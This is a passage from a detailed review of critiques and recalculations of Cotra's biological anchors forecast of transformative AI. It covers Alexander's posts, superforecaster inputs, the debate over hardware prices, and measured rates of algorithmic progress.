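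In the comments, Matthew Barnett drew the line predicted by Platt's law across a chart of past forecasts collected by AI Impacts, a research group. He thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking law. Karnofsky doubted that a proper trend line would lie close to it, so Barnett fitted one by ordinary least squares regression. The fitted line matched Platt's poorly and implied that a forecast made in 2020 should give a date more than thirty years ahead. Barnett then removed every forecast for a date after 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, and got a line much nearer to Platt's, with a median forecast 25 years ahead.

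The second regression is weak evidence. Dropping the most distant forecasts necessarily brings the average closer, and the effect is uneven because a forecast made in 1960 could look 140 years ahead before being dropped, while one made in 2015 could look only 85. The data support a looser claim, that people have long predicted that AI is a few decades away.

Karnofsky was content with that. Given his own median of about 2060, he thought "a few decades" had been a reasonable forecast in recent decades, and that even a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive compared with the ordinary view that AI was nowhere in sight. That forecast would be 40 to 50 years early by his own median, so his standard is generous. He was more convincing in arguing that Cotra's model doesn't force anyone to a forecast of thirty years, since his median was 40 years away and several people he knew had read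 the same analysis and arrived at 15 years or less.

The report's method doesn't prevent a forecaster from settling on thirty years. Cotra considered medians from 2040 to 2090 plausible, depending on the inputs, and had to use her judgement to choose within that range. Platt's law, which says that forecasts put strong AI about thirty years away, is a reason to suspect that a sense of what sounds sensible influenced her choice, but it can't show that the resulting date is wrong.

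### Alexander's post

Alexander's February 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten explains the report step by step, drawing on Karnofsky's and Shah's summaries, then retells Yudkowsky's dialogue, and finally quotes and discusses the responses. He writes as an amused outsider who can't believe that somebody estimated the computation involved in jellyfish evolving into lizards.

Before discussing Yudkowsky's critique, Alexander raises his own worry about how closely the forecasts agree. After he changed some inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet, four of the six anchors still gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and an earlier survey of 352 AI experts had a median of 2062. An optimist might say that the methods agree because they have found the truth, as hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem do, while a pessimist would suspect that people were adjusting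 their numbers.

The agreement among the anchors is mostly arithmetic. They all go through the same three trends, which reduce enormous differences in computation to a few decades, and three of them also share a formula. Their agreement therefore supports neither the optimist nor the pessimist. Their agreement with the expert survey is more interesting, since those experts had no access to Cotra's model. Alexander takes Platt's law seriously as an explanation for it.

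Alexander writes that he does not "make an update of literally zero" on reading the report. He is impressed by Shulman's argument about computation and by a table in which Christiano compares natural and artificial devices and usually finds them within a few orders of magnitude of each other. But his own view already roughly matched the Metaculus and expert forecasts, and Cotra's date lay between the two. He can't move towards Yudkowsky's distribution either, because Yudkowsky hadn't published one. Alexander compares it to a black box with "EARLY" written on it. He doubts that an earlier date would change what he or most readers ought to do.

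Metaculus is an awkward baseline for this because, as Alexander notes earlier in the post, its forecasters could have read the report. If they did, it had already influenced the beliefs he started from.

### The Victorian ship

Alexander adds a parody in which a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist takes its size as an anchor and asks when ships will be as big.

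1. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long. Ships had passed 100 metres around 1843, so their length had doubled in 15 years.
2. The scientist suspects that the *Great Eastern* is an outlier and uses 18 years instead.
3. He takes the moon to be 220 miles across, or about 350,000 metres, which is ten times too small.
4. Ships must therefore grow by a factor of 1,750, which is about 10.8 doublings.
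5. At 18 years each, that takes 194 years, and spaceships arrive in 2052.

Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get Cotra's median, and says it was easy. Undoing his two adjustments shows how easy.

| Diameter of the moon | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| 220 miles | 2020 | 2052 |
| 2,160 miles (the true figure) | 2069 | 2111 |

Either change looks harmless, but together they shift the answer by nearly a century. A respectable trend, a physical anchor and an exact year are therefore no evidence that a forecast is any good. The parody also illustrates Yudkowsky's central point simply. People first reached space in 1961, in a craft a few metres across, because engineers had learned to build rockets, which no graph of ship lengths could have shown.

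The parody likens computation in AI to length in spaceflight without showing that the two are alike. Doubling a ship's length brings it no nearer to space, whereas training a model with more computation usually makes it more capable. Alexander also gives Cotra's argument that computation and knowledge can partly replace each other, and has the parody's Victorian reply that one could always stand the ship on its end and climb it. Someone with unlimited computation could re-run evolution, or play perfect Go by searching every possible game. On this view, better ideas reduce the computation needed to do what was already possible, and Cotra's model includes a term for that.

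That reply works only because no ship of practical length could be climbed to reach space, whereas it is disputed whether brute computation can produce AI at a practical cost. The ship forecast also depends more on its anchor. A tenfold error in the distance to the moon moves the ship date by 60 years, while a tenfold error in the computation needed for training moves Cotra's date by two and a half to four years. Her forecast is therefore much harder to rig through the choice of anchor, and more exposed to errors in the trends.

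### How Alexander rendered each side

Alexander quotes Yudkowsky at length on the brain's 20 watts, the unmodelled route and the test against past algorithms. He finds two arguments strongest: that biological anchors are the wrong tool, and that new paradigms arrive unpredictably. A reader of the post alone would understand both. Alexander also points out that earlier forecasters expected AI too soon, which makes it harder for Yudkowsky to use their failures against a forecast that Yudkowsky considers too late.

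Alexander's account contains some errors and omissions. He reports Moravec's forecast of 2010 as plain fact, although it is disputed in the thread he quotes from. He attributes the estimate of 1e43 operations for evolution to Cotra, but Yudkowsky had given that figure to somebody in 2006, and Alexander's own account of her report has 1e41. He leaves out Yudkowsky's suspicion that GPT-style models would stall soon after GPT-3, which was the most testable claim in the dialogue. He describes the comments as "pretty negative", which fits the ones he quotes, but the same thread contains several defences of Yudkowsky and a notice featuring the essay as the most thoroughly argued case against such analogies that the notice's writer had seen.

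Alexander's account leaves out more of Open Philanthropy's side than of Yudkowsky's. He quotes Karnofsky on watts and on new paradigms, but reduces the first and longest part of Karnofsky's reply, on bounds and estimates, to a remark that the report "sure does include a lot of caveats!" An attentive reader could connect this remark to the upper bound, which Alexander mentions in passing when he explains the report, but Alexander never says that Karnofsky considered the point about bounds the main answer to Yudkowsky.

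Alexander's summary of Shulman's argument, by contrast, favours the report. He quotes Kosoy's remark that Xu's picture could justify biological anchors as upper bounds, but leaves out her next point, which explains why it doesn't justify the neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the report's weight. This makes Kosoy seem to be coming round to the defence of those anchors when she was identifying a gap in it.

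Few of those readers were likely to check, because the dialogue is as long as a short book, and several commenters who wanted to take it seriously said its condescending tone made it hard to get through. Karnofsky's reply makes little sense to anyone who hasn't read the dialogue. The notice that featured the dialogue recommended a short summary by a commenter, Grant Demaree, to people in a hurry, but Demaree covers only Yudkowsky's case and concludes that the 2050 estimate should be ignored. Alexander's post was the obvious choice for anyone who wanted both sides in one sitting, but it left them knowing Yudkowsky's objections much better than Karnofsky's answer.

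## Readers who changed the model's inputs

In his 2022 post, Alexander also replaced the inputs he doubted in Cotra's spreadsheet and checked how the forecast date changed. Other readers did the same over the next two years, and their median dates range from 2032 to after 2100.

### Alexander's spreadsheet test

Scott Alexander changed five of the model's inputs on Astral Codex Ten. He gave more weight than Cotra did to the lifetime anchor and less to the genome anchor. Spending 1% of GDP on one training run sounded "really high" to him, and so did 3% growth for an industrialised country. For algorithms, he used a published halving time without Cotra's adjustments. For hardware, he used the recent trend because he found her forecast too optimistic.

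| Input | Cotra | Alexander | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: lifetime, short, genome, medium, long, evolution (%) | 5, 20, 10, 30, 15, 10 | 20, 20, 0, 20, 20, 20 | both ways |
| Ceiling on spending | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP | later |
| Economic growth | 3% a year | 2% a year | later |
| Halving time for algorithms | 2 to 3 years | 1.5 years | earlier |
| Halving time for hardware prices | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | later |

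The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". Under the long horizon anchor, the chance of TAI by 2100 was now only 40%, and under the evolution anchor, TAI probably wouldn't arrive this century.

Thirteen years is more than the ten by which Cotra shortened her own median in 2022. Alexander made all the changes at once, and some partly offset others, so nobody can tell from his result how much any one of them matters.

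A rough calculation can separate them, using the medium horizon anchor's 3e34 FLOP, which is near the middle of Cotra's combined distribution, and the same simple growth rates as in the earlier examples. The result depends on whether algorithms can improve without limit. Cotra's model caps algorithmic improvement for each anchor, and in the version that the Forecasting Research Institute later ran, the cap for this anchor was a factor of 1,000.

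| Change | Affordable, no limit on algorithms | Affordable, limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2044 | 2044 |
| Spending ceiling of 0.1% | 2048 | 2051 |
| Growth of 2% | 2045 | 2045 |
| Hardware prices halve every 3.5 years | 2048 | 2052 |
| Algorithms halve the cost every 1.5 years | 2040 | 2044 |
| All four | 2044 | 2064 |

The four changes cancel out almost exactly if algorithmic gains have no limit. With a thousandfold limit, the faster algorithmic progress reaches it by 2035 and then stops helping, while slower hardware progress and smaller budgets continue to delay the date. The last row's date of 2064 is close to Alexander's result, but partly by luck, since the same calculation gives 2044 with no changes, while Cotra's full model has a median of 2052. Her trends flatten gradually, whereas the table assumes they continue at their full rate until they reach a limit.

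Readers who think Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too slow would change very little by correcting it without also raising the limit. However fast algorithms improve, a project in the second column can't afford the run much before 2044.

The new weights could hardly move the median, because Alexander added weight at both ends. Cotra put 35% on anchors below the medium horizon one and 25% on those above it, while Alexander put 40% on each side. In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, he similarly observes that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. That is true of the median, but the chances of very early and very late dates come largely from the other anchors, so removing them would produce a much narrower forecast.

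His lower ceiling on spending seems inconsistent with the rest of the post. At 0.1% of GDP and 2% growth, the largest budget in 2040 would be about $31 billion. A few paragraphs earlier, he wrote that Google would be able to afford a $100 billion training run by then, and noted that the Manhattan Project took 0.5% of GDP at its peak.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a later rebuild of the model, counts only physical computation and ignores better algorithms. The only parameter left to choose is the spending ceiling, the most that anyone will ever spend on a training run. Ignoring algorithmic progress can only make the predicted date later, so the simplification is better suited to an upper bound than to an estimate.

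### How much depends on cheaper hardware

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model rested on one assumption, that Moore's Law will continue. Moore's Law originally described how fast chips gain transistors, but in this debate it means the steady fall in the price of computation. On this view, if computation keeps getting cheaper, there will eventually be enough of it for anything, even simulating 500 million years of evolution, so the anchors matter little to the forecast.

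The same rough calculation gives him considerable support. If hardware prices had stopped falling in 2020 and everything else went as Cotra assumed, including the thousandfold limit on algorithmic improvement, a project spending 1% of US GDP in 2100 could afford less than a hundredth of the computation that the medium horizon anchor requires. Without that limit, the training run would become affordable in about 2066, 22 years late.

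His objection is weaker for the years up to 2040, when growing budgets increase the available compute far more than cheaper chips do. Once spending reaches its ceiling, cheaper chips contribute more than spending growth, so the objection matters most for the late dates and the anchors that require the most compute.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett questioned Cotra's assumption that the price of computation would fall faster than it had in the previous decade, when it halved about every 3.5 years. He thought Karnofsky's claim that computation would become plentiful this century followed mainly from this assumption, and he gave only a 20% chance to a lasting return to faster progress. He also noted that under the conservative inputs in Cotra's sensitivity analysis, nobody gets very close to being able to re-run evolution by 2100.

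A commenter from the chip industry added a reason for doubt. The cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy about every 25, so by around 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Another reader answered that more expensive factories also make more chips, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The first commenter replied that smaller factories lose so much efficiency that this couldn't go on indefinitely. Even if the commenter is right, the worst of the problem would come decades after Cotra's median forecast.

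In his retrospective, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that he had never entirely understood nostalgebraist's objection, because a forecast has many background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. He thought the model was still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He added that AGI now seemed likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down.

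The meteor is a poor comparison because nobody enters a rate for meteors in the spreadsheet. Users do enter a halving time for prices, which moves the answer by years, and Alexander himself had changed it in 2022. His second point is better, because if TAI arrives in the next decade or so, it won't matter what chips would have cost in 2070.

Readers who predicted slower hardware progress have so far also been wrong about the starting price of computation. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best chips already delivered 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar in 2023. Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 was 4e17, about a tenth of that. She raised it to 3.8e18 in 2022, and an appendix to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the reasons. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as her reference machine, large companies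 paid a half to a third of the rental prices she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these explain nearly the whole gap. They correct the starting price but don't settle whether prices will halve every 2.5 years or every 3.5 from there.

### Single values and overconfidence

Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra used a very wide distribution for the training requirement but a single guess for each trend in hardware, algorithms and spending, so the final curve left out her uncertainty about those trends. He thought that including it would make the forecast much wider, and that slower hardware progress would also make it later. Before 2020 he had believed that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he still believed this after reading the report.

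In November 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same objection but reached the opposite conclusion. He thought the model was probably overconfident because it treats hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". When he reworked the model, its median moved from 2052 to about 2036, or to 2032 in a more aggressive version. His personal estimate, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model, was 2041.

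His best-guess version differs from Cotra's in four main ways:

- A transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computing power, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much. Brains, he argued, have to learn from little data, with little energy, and can't learn in parallel as machines can.
- Algorithms halve the cost every 1.3 to 1.6 years.
- The evolution anchor gets 3% and the genome anchor 1%, down from 10% each, and the lifetime anchor rises to 10%.
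- Hardware prices halve every 2.8 years, slightly slower than in the report.

The first of these changes probably had the largest effect. Because model size enters Cotra's formula twice, a model about thirty times smaller needs about 500 times less computation to train. By the rough calculation, that alone moves the medium horizon anchor from 2044 to 2037. The faster algorithms move it five years earlier if there is no limit on them, and less than one year earlier if there is.

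Hobbhahn stressed that he had collected his disagreements before checking how they changed the forecast date. Only his assumption of slower hardware progress made the date later. In December 2023 he added that he had probably been wrong about that assumption, and that his median for AGI was now 2030 or earlier.

Barnett and Alexander both thought the report was overconfident, but they disagreed about the direction. Barnett wanted wider uncertainty and slower hardware progress, and the slower hardware made his dates later. One reader pointed out under his post that wider uncertainty alone should raise the probability of TAI by 2030, because it puts more probability on both early and late dates. Alexander came to the same view in 2026. On Astral Codex Ten he notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median, and suggests that distributions for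 the trends would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified the decisive trend.

Cotra's aggressive and conservative versions are a kind of sensitivity analysis, but they change several inputs at once, which makes them less useful for deciding which input to research next.

### The tournament forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made it possible to replace some of Cotra's guesses with other people's. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks made predictions in teams. Three of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, published in July 2023, puts the answers into the model.

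Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions. The Institute focused on the superforecasters because too few of the responding experts specialised in AI.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 in 2025, raised to 3.8e18 in 2022 | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Halving time for hardware prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
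| Doubling time for spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time for algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The forecasters' questions don't exactly match Cotra's inputs. They predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra meant the price a large company pays. The question about algorithms concerned image recognition, a narrow task on which Cotra expected faster progress than on transformative AI. Nobody asked the forecasters about the training requirement, so the Institute kept Cotra's distribution for it.

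| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median for TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

"Most aggressive" and "most conservative" here are roughly the ends of a 90% confidence interval for the group's median, so individual forecasters disagreed more than these rows suggest.

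The Institute found that most of the forty-year gap comes from the inputs for how fast hardware gets cheaper and, above all, how fast spending grows. The rough calculation gives a similar result. Changing only spending to the forecasters' figures delays the medium horizon anchor from 2044 to 2057, or to 2066 with the thousandfold limit on algorithms. Changing only hardware prices delays it to 2047, or to 2051 with the limit.

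The forecasters did worst on spending. At the rate they forecast, the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, whereas Cotra's model allows about $500 billion. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. In a comment under *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "honestly baffled how they could be so bad". Another commenter reminded him that the forecasts came before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI.

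Part of the problem is that the Institute inferred one constant doubling time, 8.4 years, from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. That rate gives only $57 million for 2030. But Kokotajlo, correcting some of his own figures, gives the median forecast for 2030 as $100 million, which means doubling about every four years until then. The superforecasters' predictions were too low either way, though not quite as low as the model's input implied.

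The superforecasters didn't believe the 2090 date either. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Their answers weren't entirely consistent, since they also gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100. Still, they plainly didn't accept the model, and the Institute warns against reading the model's output as their view.

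Hadshar then went through the arguments on each side and chose her own inputs, speaking for herself and not for the Institute, where she worked. She assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $650 million, that spending would double every three years, that hardware would improve at close to Cotra's rate, and that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. These inputs gave about a 53% chance that the training run would be affordable by 2050, a little higher than Cotra's. She largely ignored the tournament's spending forecasts because the early ones had already proved wrong, and that was enough to undo most of the forty years.

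Kokotajlo thought the exercise focused on the wrong inputs. He considered the training requirement the most important and most subjective input, and replacing Cotra's distribution for it with one he found reasonable, while leaving everything else alone, gives a median date of about 2030. At the report's rates, the largest project in 2030 can pay for about 1.5e29 FLOP, so his median requirement would have to be about 200,000 times lower than the medium horizon anchor's, between those of the lifetime and short horizon anchors. Hadshar agreed that the requirement matters more, but answered that for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, the other inputs can still move the median date from 2050 to 2090. Both are right, because how sensitive the model is to its inputs depends on the distribution a reader starts with.

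### Roodman's objection to mixing the anchors

David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft in April 2020, questioned Cotra's use of a weighted average to combine the six anchor distributions. He pointed out that if the anchors are uncertain measurements of the same quantity, the standard Bayesian method is to multiply the distributions, which favours values that none of them rules out.

Averaging the anchors' distributions and multiplying them can give very different answers. If the lifetime anchor, centred on 1e28 FLOP, and the evolution anchor, centred on 1e41, are equally uncertain, averaging them leaves two separate humps, one around each value. Multiplying them gives a single hump, narrower than either original, around 3e34, a value unlikely under both anchors. Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, not to multiply them mechanically. He suggested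 a single framework with two levels of training, one like an animal's lifetime and one like evolution.

Readers who discussed the review thought the reviewer had misunderstood the anchors. Cotra treats them as rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like, and short and long horizons can't both be right. Averaging them would be like hearing one witness say a thief went north and another say south, and concluding that the thief stayed put. This reply seems correct for the horizon anchors but works less well for the evolution anchor, which even Alexander regarded as an extreme upper bound, though Cotra still counted it as one of six hypotheses.

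### What reached later readers

Karnofsky's and Ho's explainers came out too early to include Hobbhahn's review or the tournament. Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten covered only some of the recalculations. He counts nostalgebraist's critique among the rare good ones and credits Hobbhahn with spotting both the overconfidence and the slow rate of algorithmic progress. He also reports a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who put measured growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model and got 2030.

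He doesn't mention Hobbhahn's much smaller model, although it probably moved the date more than the algorithms did. He also doesn't mention the tournament, so his readers don't learn that a group of experienced forecasters had been much further out on spending than Cotra was. He leaves out Barnett's post and Roodman's review too.

In 2022 he tested the model by changing four of its inputs. He sped up algorithmic progress, which moved the forecast date earlier, and made three other changes that pushed it later. By 2026 he thought that a bad estimate of algorithmic progress had thrown off the whole forecast. His 2022 change to that input had been in the right direction but too small.

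## Algorithmic progress in the summaries and in measurements since 2020

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her other inputs. In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander blames this input most for her forecast date, which now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra based her rate of progress mainly on a single study of image recognition, then lowered it. Most later estimates are several times faster, though they are very uncertain.

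### Where the rate came from

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation was needed over time to reach a fixed level of performance. They took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012. The most efficient 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They also showed that better software had halved the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

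Cotra knew of one other systematic study, a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace, but didn't examine it closely because it mostly predated the boom in deep learning. Christiano, who knew the survey, thought it was consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months.

In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra explains why the compute needed to train a transformative model might fall more slowly than it had for the problems already measured. Those problems were narrow and had clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers could work directly on the score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so savings would have to carry over from other work. Such a model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She saw "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate than the published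 ones.

She chose a rate and a limit for each anchor:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times |

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time means that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.7 a year, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 at Cotra's rates. Her slowest rate is close to a doubling only every five years, which Hernandez and Brown had written would be a clear sign that progress had slowed.

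In the same table, however, Cotra gave the most demanding anchors the fastest progress and the most room for it, assuming that a harder problem leaves more to improve.

### What the write-ups passed on

Ho covers algorithmic progress in one bullet point of his Epoch AI explainer. He names the study, its 44-fold gain, a doubling of efficiency every two to three years, and a cap that depends on the anchor. He doesn't say that Cotra had slowed the rate or that she had thought about this input least. An attentive reader could have noticed the gap, because Ho dates the 44-fold gain to 2012 to 2018, which is a doubling every 13 months, not every two to three years.

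Ho also uses the 44-fold figure earlier, to explain why Cotra concentrated on computation. He writes that computation had grown 10 billion times since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown "a comparatively small amount". This comparison undervalues algorithmic progress. The 44-fold gain is a reduction in the computation needed to match a standard that researchers had already reached in 2012, so it is weak evidence of how much algorithmic progress improved the most capable models.

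Shah's newsletter explained why Cotra slowed the rate of algorithmic progress and mentioned her assumption that harder problems allow more progress. He gave the limits as one to five orders of magnitude, although the smallest in her list is two. Karnofsky's opening caveat on Cold Takes is that the method as a whole needs many assumptions and uncertain estimates, which counts against its reliability. This caveat is fair, but it doesn't identify which estimate to distrust.

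The specific warning appeared mostly in critical and technical texts. nostalgebraist quoted it almost as an aside in a critique mainly about Moore's Law, and Hadshar put it in footnotes. Alexander tried a faster rate in his 2022 spreadsheet test.

### Alexander's explanation in 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander asks how a report with such good premises could predict such a late date. In 2022 he had found the premises unintuitive, especially that one could measure better technology as a multiple of computation. By 2026 he thought they had held up. AI had improved along fairly smooth trends as companies built enormous data centres, and the anchors seemed to fit how far AI had come and how far it had to go.

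He then compares the growth rates that Cotra and Tom Davidson had assumed with measurements by Epoch AI. In Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, AI can speed up AI research. Open Philanthropy describes the effective compute in the largest training run as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and money spent, so the yearly growth multiples can be multiplied together. On Epoch AI's figures, physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

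Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. If training TAI takes twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, reaching that level from 2020 would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year (2042) or about 12 years at 10.7-fold (2032).

The 3.6 is probably a slip, since it is also his figure for the measured growth of physical computation. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years.

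Her forecast had compute growing faster before 2025 than after it. She expected budgets to rise more than a hundredfold by 2025, which would bring a project from about 1e23 FLOP to the equivalent of 1.6e27, or four orders of magnitude in five years. After that, spending would double every two years, so the remaining eight orders of magnitude would take until 2045. Capping spending at 1% of GDP adds about a year, and the gradual flattening of the hardware and algorithm trends accounts for most of the rest of the delay to 2052.

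Cotra's spending and price forecasts imply that physical computation would grow between 3.5-fold and 4.6-fold a year up to 2025, which is about what happened. Alexander is right that she was close on computation and far too low on algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year for five years, instead of the 1.3-fold she forecast, her forecast of effective compute ends up about 60 times too low.

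For the years after 2025, however, slower growth in physical computation explains nearly half of the difference between 2.5-fold and 10.7-fold. Cotra may still be right about that slower growth, since nobody can increase a training budget several-fold every year for long.

Alexander also writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast "very close". That is true only if one also removes the limits. Without a limit, threefold annual gains starting in 2020 would make the medium horizon anchor's training run affordable in about 2032. With Cotra's thousandfold limit, the date stays at about 2044. Six years of threefold gains make a 729-fold improvement, so if the measurements are right and apply to this kind of training, most of the improvement Cotra allowed by 2100 has already happened.

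Alexander's retrospective counts five anchors instead of six and gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but neither discrepancy affects his argument. He also quotes nostalgebraist, who was glad Cotra had said how little time she spent on algorithms but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was right in spirit, because the forecast did depend heavily on one or two inputs, though the decisive one turned out to be algorithms rather than Moore's Law.

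He still regards the report as an encouraging case for forecasting, because one or two better numbers would have made its date look prescient six years later. He is more critical of people who dismissed it because any such model might be wrong, and points out that an unreliable forecast can also err by giving too late a date.

### The report card on Davidson's model

Alexander's measured rates came through John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which compares Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Crox's own figures are slightly different, at about 2.5-fold growth a year in the original model and about twelvefold in reality. Davidson's model had dated AI capable of automating the whole economy to about 2040. Crox made two changes, and his results show what each is worth:

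| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

He then allowed for slower growth as training runs became harder to pay for, and got a central scenario of 2027 to 2028, a conservative scenario of 2035 and a mean of 2030.

Crox based the lower requirement on a guess about the AI systems of late 2024. He supposed that they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and put their training at around 1e27 effective FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Counting up from the 2024 systems, Crox got 2e32 FLOP for full automation, where Davidson had used 1e36. He calls the new growth rates "straightforward and uncontroversial" and the lower requirement "more debatable". He also says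 that the 2.5% is hard to base on data and could be several times too high or too low.

Alexander says that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the model and got 2030. He leaves out the 5,000-fold cut in the requirement. Measured growth rates alone, including the faster growth in physical computation, moved the date by only five or six years. The report card therefore supports Alexander's view that the old growth rates were much too low, but it doesn't show that they explain the whole error.

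### How fast algorithms have improved

Alexander attributes Cotra's low rate to her reliance on an easy task. He writes that later research found the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance was easy and researchers had already made the obvious efficiency gains, while many more remained to be found at the frontier.

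Cotra's choice of a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold a year accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and threefold a year, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from her source, because 1.7-fold is itself well below threefold.

Ho and Shah, who had each summarised the report, later helped to measure algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the group built a statistical model that puts many of them on one scale and used it to compare AI models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

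Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The error bars on the individual estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Developers often don't publish how much computation they used, so statistical models rely on strong assumptions to fill the gaps. Parker Whitfill argued, for example, that one well-known estimate might be up to nine times too fast because it treats all labs as having equally good methods at any given time.

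Even the bottom of the 80% range is faster than the rate Cotra used. The choice within the range affects the date less than one might expect, as the same twelve orders of magnitude show when physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year:

| Algorithms improve each year | Effective compute grows | Twelve orders of magnitude, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| 3-fold | 10.8-fold | 2032 |
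| 6-fold | 22-fold | 2029 |
| 10-fold | 36-fold | 2028 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first correction. Tripling the measured rate again brings the date forward by only about four years.

One of Cotra's reasons for caution still applies to the newer estimates. They rely on benchmarks, and developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally better at real work. Epoch AI treats this as a reason for only slightly more scepticism, because models do generalise to some extent. The objection is weaker than it was in 2020 because the benchmarks now cover much more than image recognition, but nobody has measured how fast the compute needed to train a transformative model is falling.

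### Whether the gains came from computation

Alexander writes that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute", but his own figures imply that compute and algorithms contributed almost equally. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute contributes a little over half of the growth in effective compute. If algorithms improve sixfold, compute's share falls to about two fifths.

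Measurements of algorithmic progress include gains from more than algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that better training data may account for most of the gains, because developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often artificial text aimed at the skills they want. In one early case, researchers trained a small language model on the outputs of a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation.

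Some improvements also reduce the computation needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. The review describes experiments comparing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with a modern Transformer. At 1e15 FLOP the Transformer needed about 6 times less computation to do equally well, and at 3e16 FLOP about 26 times less. Extended to 1e23 FLOP, the trend gives a factor of over 20,000, though this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Most of the total gain came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

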